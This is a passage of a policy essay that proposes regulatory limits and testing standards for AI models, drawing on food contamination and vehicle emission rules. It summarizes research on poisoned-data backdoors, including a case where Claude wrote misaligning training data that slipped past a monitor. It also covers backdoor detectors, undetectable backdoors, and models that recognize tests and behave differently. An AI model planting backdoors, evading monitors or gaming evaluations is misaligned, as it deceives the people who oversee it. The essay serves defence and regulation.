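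In these experiments, blending datasets created the defect, whereas blending dirty food with clean food only hides dirt that was already there. A data supplier could test its own dataset by training a model on it, find nothing wrong, and sell it to a developer whose other data activate the backdoor. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, and some poisoned datasets also produced the backdoor without any clean data. It is unclear how often this would happen by accident or how easily an attacker could rely on it, but testing each dataset separately is not enough.

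Screening the data for suspicious content can also fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) had Claude write training data meant to make a small research model misaligned while still passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favored the attacker by letting Claude practice against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defenses. An outside attacker would have a harder time, but an employee with access to the monitor might not.

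Filters can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up in fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, the trait remained when the prompts were removed from the training data, but disappeared when the prompts were kept and a different model wrote the responses. A developer therefore can't assume that deleting every example that looks bad has removed the behavior.

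### What detectors find

If neither quantity works as a limit, a standard could require developers to search the finished model for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented tool for language models, a scanner from Microsoft. Models memorize training text, so a backdoored model tends to leak pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these leaks, tests fragments of them as triggers, and checks whether the model's attention to a fragment is unusual or its output suddenly becomes very predictable.

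According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because these samples are small, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the scanner finds at least 76 percent of such backdoors and wrongly flags at most 21 percent of clean models. The results apply only to backdoors that always produce the same output, in models with up to 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds and calls it one component of a defense. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that only rents access to a model can't use it.

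False alarms matter a great deal because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 models on a sharing site have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88 percent of the backdoors but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. The scanner would find about nine backdoors and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Published false-alarm rates may not hold for models trained in other ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that looks for unusual changes in a model's weights after fine-tuning. It falsely flagged two clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. Correcting for the overall size of the changes reduced the false alarms from two in six clean models to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. But no false alarms in six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 39 percent.

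A tester without access to a model's weights has to send prompts and hope to hit a trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether feeding a model's responses back to it as new prompts would help. Feeding responses back found triggers in 2.16 percent of attempts, compared with 0.83 percent for repeating the same prompt, and raised false alarms in 0.17 percent of attempts on clean models. In one of the six models, neither method found anything, so the 2.16 percent rate doesn't apply to every backdoor. For a backdoor with that rate, 138 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of finding it.

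It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activations to detect when a backdoor was about to take effect. Given one such case and one normal case, it scored the backdoor case as more suspicious more than 99 percent of the time. However, the researchers had built these backdoors themselves, and a service that handles a billion prompts a day would need far fewer false alarms than that figure guarantees. Such a monitor could still stop an attack whose trigger nobody had found.

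Results from a large US government program are less encouraging. From 2020, the intelligence research agency IARPA paid several teams to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, and tested their detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Working backward to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing power. The report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models.

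### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Better detectors will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, if standard cryptography is secure, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier and nobody can find it by sending the classifier inputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would be as hard as forging a signature.

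The same paper describes backdoors that remain hidden even from someone who can inspect the entire model, including its weights, though only for certain simple types of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to neural networks whose inner workings an attacker has scrambled, and to language models.

These results do not cover every attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the weights and equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. In tests on four language models,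 no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

This helps, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, which are usually available only after an attack or a lucky find. Kaneko's proof also covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. People who control the training process or can edit the weights directly are the attackers most able to hide a backdoor from every test. A standard therefore has to deal with them before they act, as the US rule on food does with employees.

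### What a standard can require instead

Zero tolerance is appropriate for planted backdoors, but the standard has to specify how to search for them. It also has to allow for triggers with an innocent explanation. The TrojAI program found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning a wrong shortcut, such as identifying a cow by the grass in the picture. Some developers also plant harmless triggers so that they can later prove that a copied model is theirs. Finding a trigger is therefore a reason to investigate, much as finding a trace of a banned drug in meat is under EU rules.

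Attackers can also practice against a published search, as Claude did against the monitor. An outside body should keep part of the search secret and change it regularly.

A standard can still include a number if the number describes how well the search finds backdoors. Food laboratories check their methods by adding a known amount of a contaminant to clean samples and seeing whether they find it. A tester can do the same by planting harmless backdoors in some copies of a model and counting how many the search team finds. The detection rate then comes from the model being tested instead of from a paper about much smaller models.

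The rate covers only the kinds of backdoor that the tester thought of. In the TrojAI program, methods that worked for one type of AI often failed for another. Backdoors that a tester adds by fine-tuning may also be easier to find than ones that entered early in training. Checking this would mean training a large model from scratch dozens of times, which would be far too expensive.

Provenance controls are records and restrictions that show where data and weights came from and who could change them. They don't depend on recognizing a backdoor, so they are the only defense here that also works against undetectable ones. They are strongest for weights and fine-tuning data, which few people handle, and much weaker for web text. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to vet such text fully, and even a perfect record of a page's source doesn't show that the page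 is harmless.

The best combination is probably strict provenance controls, a search with a measured detection rate, and a ban on releasing a model in which the search has found something.

### A specimen clause

A standard for models that many people or companies use could include the following clause:

1. Definition. A backdoor is harmful behavior that a particular trigger produces at least half the time, across many unrelated requests, and that the same requests practically never produce without it. It counts whether or not somebody planted it.

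2. Number. A developer may not release a model with a known backdoor. The search must be able to find at least 75 percent of planted backdoors and must flag fewer than 10 percent of clean models, both with 95 percent confidence.

3. Test. An outside body makes 69 copies of the finished model. It plants a different harmless backdoor in each of 40 copies and fine-tunes the other 29 on clean data, with varied training settings. The search team doesn't know which copies are which. It may miss at most five backdoors and may not flag any clean copy. It then searches the original model in the same way.

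4. Provenance. The developer keeps a written plan that identifies every point where someone could alter the training data, code or weights, including its own employees. Two people approve each change, and the developer stores digital fingerprints of every dataset and version. It reviews the plan once a year and before each new model.

5. Response. If anyone finds a backdoor, the developer withdraws the model, reports the finding and investigates the origin. It may release the model again after returning to a version from before the backdoor appeared and repeating the search.

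6. Exceptions. Triggers that only identify the model's owner are allowed if the developer discloses them to the tester and they cause no harm.

The 75 percent figure comes from what detectors already achieve. Microsoft's result of 36 out of 41 would just meet it, although nobody has shown that the scanner works as well on the largest models. Varied training settings are necessary because the weight-comparing detector's false alarms were on models that had learned at an unusual speed.

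A search that misses a quarter of backdoors provides limited reassurance. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about one in 4,000 of those that pass will still have one. The search could miss a much larger share of backdoors planted by attackers who have studied it. The 75 percent detection threshold should therefore rise as detectors improve, and no one should present it as the probability that a model has no backdoor.

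Developers may object to withdrawing a model when they could train the backdoor out of it. Reese and colleagues report that such repairs reduce the danger but can leave some of it behind, and no one can currently verify that a repaired model is clean. Reverting to an earlier version is safer, but it is possible only if the developer has kept the records that the clause requires.

Small companies will find 69 copies and an outside tester expensive. The US rule on intentional adulteration exempts food businesses with sales below $10 million a year, though they must still prove their size. This makes sense for food because a small factory usually reaches few people, but a model from a three-person company can reach millions of users within weeks. An exemption for AI should therefore depend on how many people use a model and what it can do on their behalf, such as moving money or changing software,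 rather than on the size of its developer.

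## Enforcing the limit and revising it

According to FDA's *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000), the agency will take legal action to remove food at or above an action level from the market. In practice it usually begins by inspecting the factory and asking the company for a recall.

FDA's *Guide for the Control of Molluscan Shellfish* lists the recall rules, which cover both recalls that the FDA requests and recalls that a company starts itself. The FDA assesses the health hazard and assigns each recall a class: Class I if serious harm or death is reasonably likely, Class II if any harm is probably temporary, and Class III if harm is unlikely. Since 2011, the FDA has also been able to order a recall of food that could cause serious illness or death, but it has no such general power over drugs.

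The FDA needs less evidence at the border, where it may refuse a shipment that appears to break the law. In September 2018, it stopped imports of every drug ingredient Zhejiang Huahai made, not only valsartan. The government has to go to court to seize goods already in the country, and what it must prove depends on the kind of limit the product exceeded.

### Tolerances and action levels in court

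A tolerance is a regulation with the force of law. If a food exceeds one, the government only has to prove how much of the contaminant the food contains, whereas for a food that exceeds an action level, it still has to convince the court that the food is adulterated. A federal appeals court described action levels as in-house guidelines in *United States v. Boston Farm Center Inc*, a 1979 case about corn with aflatoxin.

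The FDA's action level for aflatoxin in corn was 20 parts per billion. In 1980, the agency announced that it would allow up to 100 in a certain harvest meant for animal feed. Two public interest groups and a consumer sued, arguing that the FDA had to set a tolerance because the law says the government "shall promulgate regulations" on unavoidable poisons. In *Young v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court found the law ambiguous and accepted the FDA's view that it could choose whether to set one.

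When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) struck down the action level for a different reason. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it can bind anyone. The FDA had not done so because it regarded action levels as mere statements of policy. But its regulations said that food above the level "will be deemed to be adulterated", and companies needed an exemption to sell such food. The FDA also conceded that it could hardly prosecute anyone for corn below 20 parts per billion. The judges concluded that the agency "has bound itself".

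The action level thus protected producers whose food fell below it more firmly than it protected consumers from food above it. The FDA softened the wording in 1990, and under the eCFR's *Unavoidable Contaminants in Food for Human Consumption and Food-Packaging Material* (1977), an action level is now the level of contamination at which food "may be regarded as adulterated".

If an agency issued a limit for AI models as guidance, the limit would have the same weakness. Suppose the guidance allows unsafe outputs for 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. A developer with a rate of 3 in 1,000 could argue in court that its chatbot is safe enough, and the agency would have to prove the danger without relying on the limit. A developer just under the limit could expect the agency to leave it alone. If the agency treated the guidance as binding, a court might strike the guidance down.

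Vague laws have also become riskier for US agencies. The 1986 decision relied on courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. A legislature that wants binding limits for AI should therefore state that the agency may set them and that exceeding one is a violation in itself.

Guidance is still useful in the first few years. The FDA's rules provide for action levels where a foreseeable change in technology could soon make a tolerance inappropriate, and AI meets that condition. An agency could start with an action level, invite comments on it, and turn it into a binding limit once testers agree on how to measure the defect.

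### Producing up to the limit

Critics say numerical limits give companies a license to pollute up to the number. For example, before its current ban on blending, the FDA sometimes let producers mix aflatoxin-contaminated corn with clean corn. A producer could mix one part corn at 50 parts per billion with two parts at 5, meet the limit of 20, and sell corn that would otherwise have been worthless.

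However, many producers stay well below their limits, as the FDA reports for insect fragments. In 2008, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found the same for water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. When regulators fined one mill, others nearby reduced their pollution too, including those that already complied. Pollution varies from day to day, so a mill that aims for exactly the permitted amount will often exceed it.

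Testing creates a similar safety margin for AI, since a model needs a true defect rate well below the limit to be fairly sure of passing. But the margin shrinks as tests get larger. In the earlier plans for a limit of 1 in 1,000, the margin fell from a factor of 58 with 2,995 responses to less than 3 with about 17,000. A regulator that enlarges its test therefore gives developers less reason to stay far below the limit, and may have to lower the limit to compensate.

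The FDA's rule that manufacturers must reduce contamination as far as feasible is hard to enforce, because inspectors and companies can disagree about what is feasible. European car rules are more precise. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to those rules, a manufacturer can declare a maximum for a model's emissions that is lower than the legal limit. If cars in use exceed the declared value by more than the measurement error, the manufacturer must correct the problem, even if the cars meet the legal limit. AI developers could likewise declare the unsafe-output rate they measured before release and be held to it. Some would declare a cautiously high rate, but customers could compare the declarations.

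Another answer is to schedule a lower limit in advance, but the schedule needs dates. In 1973, the FDA set "temporary" tolerances for PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, to allow time to eliminate them from food. In 1979, it lowered the tolerance for milk from 2.5 to 1.5 parts per million of fat. That limit was still in force in July 2026, still labeled temporary in the regulation.

### The Volkswagen defeat device

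A lower limit achieves little if a product behaves differently during the test than in normal use. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars on the road. Their results led regulators to investigate, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

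Volkswagen had installed software that recognized official tests. It used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the government's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted to using the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States (Yacobucci, 2015).

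US law already banned such "defeat devices", but the cars had passed every official test. The researchers found the problem because anyone could drive a car outside those tests.

### A tolerated excess that shrank

The European Union had planned road tests before the scandal, and made them compulsory for new car models in September 2017. Diesel cars could emit at most 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer in the laboratory. On the road, the EU multiplied this limit by a "conformity factor":

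road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

| New models from | Conformity factor | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The Joint Research Centre, a research service of the European Commission, tested 117 diesel and petrol cars on the road and reported the results in *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). About a quarter were older models that had never had to pass a road test. Most of the diesel cars among them far exceeded their laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams, emitting up to several grams. All of the roughly 90 newer cars met their road limits.

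The Joint Research Centre belongs to the institution that wrote the rules, and its result holds only for the driving conditions those rules cover. Still, the improvement is large, and it was already visible in cars approved under the lenient factor of 2.1. The laboratory limit of 80 milligrams had been in force since 2014, so the better test deserves most of the credit, rather than a stricter limit.

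The first factor gave manufacturers time to adapt and allowed for portable instruments being less accurate than a laboratory, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016). From 2020, the factor allowed only for measurement error, which the EU put at 43 percent and later, with better instruments, at 10 percent.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the tolerated excess. In December 2018, an EU court ruled that the Commission had no authority to introduce the factors on its own. The EU's highest court set this ruling aside in January 2022, but only because the cities had no right to sue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022).

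At first, an AI standard may also have to tolerate a higher defect rate in real use than in testing. If so, it should state how much of the difference allows for measurement error and how much gives developers time to comply, and it should set an end date for the allowance for compliance time. Otherwise developers can present a concession to industry as a technical necessity.

### Models that recognize tests

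AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

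These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test on their own, because the researchers asked them directly. A model may also notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of all six models it covers distinguish test prompts from real ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Bharadwaj describes a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models more often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated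 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behavior.

A test could also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the request seems to have no real consequences.

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to behave differently in tests, a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. A standard should forbid developers to train models to recognize safety tests, but this ban would not cover accidental cases. Detecting those requires comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue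 an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

### Evidence from real use

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to make tests more like real use. The company takes recent conversations with an older model and replaces the last response with one written by the new model. It counts the unwanted responses to forecast how often they will occur after release, and can later check the forecast against real conversations with the new model.

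According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models identified these replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real conversations, and much less often than traditional tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92 percent of the time.

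There is less evidence that the forecasts predict the size of the changes well. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the truth than the old model's rate was. A method no better than assuming the old rate would do at least this well about 11 percent of the time. Replaying random conversations is also an inefficient way to find rare harms. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a dangerous response, a developer has to replay about 30 million to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. And past conversations contain no examples of uses that people have not yet invented.

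OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot see them. The company with the most to lose from a bad result therefore holds the best evidence. A regulator could send auditors to work inside the company, draw their own sample, and take away only the counts.

Outsiders can also test the product by using it as any other customer would, as the researchers did with the Volkswagens. Testers could send requests from ordinary accounts, at irregular times and mixed with harmless questions. Some companies' terms of use prohibit benchmarking, so the law would have to give approved testers a right to test this way.

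### What counts as a breach

A single unsafe output does not show that a chatbot exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose an auditor examines the responses to 10,000 harmful requests from real use, and people check every response that a judge model flags. At the limit, there would be 10 unsafe outputs on average. If the requests are independent and the reviewers make no mistakes, the auditor can conclude the following with 95 percent confidence:

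| Unsafe outputs in 10,000 | Conclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The service meets the limit | None |
| 5 to 15 | Unclear | The developer looks for a cause and the auditor takes a larger sample |
| 16 or more | The service exceeds the limit | The developer has to fix or withdraw it by a deadline |

With monthly audits, a service exactly at the limit would have a 45 percent chance of at least one result of 16 or more within a year. The regulator should therefore confirm such a result with a second sample before imposing a fine, but the developer can start looking for the cause right away.

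Other defects need different triggers. One confirmed set of usable weapon instructions should lead to an investigation even if the rate is within the limit, much as European authorities investigate small traces of a banned drug. Any confirmed backdoor is a breach. For memorized text, the owner of a work may be the first to notice that a chatbot recites it.

Developers will detect most breaches first, because they have access to the conversations. They should have to report each breach within days, and the penalty for hiding a breach should be much higher than the penalty for the breach itself. Otherwise a developer that looks carefully for defects would face more fines than one that does not look.

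### Recalling a model

If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a recall can be faster than any food recall. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order. Returning to an earlier version or tightening a filter often harms customers less than switching the model off, provided the developer has tested that the change removes the defect.

Published weights are different because anyone may have a copy. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3, an open model, through its developer's service, which had a filter, and through another company's service, which ran the official weights without that filter. If the developer improved its filter, users of the second service would not benefit.

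A developer can still partly recall published weights by withdrawing the files, publishing a corrected version and warning everyone it knows to be using the old one. Sites that share models can remove their copies, and companies that run the model for others can switch to the new version. These steps would probably reach many ordinary users, who don't run large models on their own computers, but they would not reach someone who saved the old weights to misuse them.

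Food recalls are also incomplete. Dollar Tree stores still had the contaminated applesauce on their shelves in December 2023, more than a month after the recall. But the pouches eventually sell out or expire, while copies of a model's weights can circulate indefinitely. Since a recall cannot undo the release of weights, the stricter tests should come before release. For critical defects, the developer should have to show that the model meets the limit without any filter.

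### When to revise the limit

New evidence can justify a higher limit as well as a lower one. FDA's *Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Feeds* explains that the agency chose 20 parts per billion for all food and feed in 1969, partly because its laboratories could measure that amount. Later studies showed that some animals could safely eat more without endangering people who ate their meat. The FDA now allows up to 300 parts per billion in corn for beef cattle in their final months of fattening.

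A better test can tighten a limit by accident, as happened with drug residues. Suppose a model has an unsafe-output rate of 0.08 percent on the old test and 0.24 percent on a new one that finds more failures. Under a limit of 0.1 percent, the model would now fail even though it hasn't changed. The regulator should run both tests on the same models for a while, then decide openly whether to raise the limit to match the new test or keep it and accept a stricter standard.

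Incident data can supply the probability that an unsafe output causes harm, which is the hardest quantity to estimate beforehand. If a limit based on harm assumed that one fraudulent email in 1,000 causes a loss, and investigations show that one in 100 does, the limit should fall to a tenth of its previous value. If a service's traffic doubles, the limit should fall by half, even if the model stays the same.

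The limit needs a review when a new model can do something more dangerous than its predecessors, because an output that was a minor defect in an old model may be a critical one in a model that can carry out the plan it describes. A yearly review would catch most such changes, and the regulator should be able to call an earlier one after a serious incident. Between reviews, a schedule like the one for cars could lower the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000 on a date announced two years ahead, unless the regulator publishes a reason to wait. Passing the test for the new limit would take about 9,000 responses without a defect, instead of 3,000.
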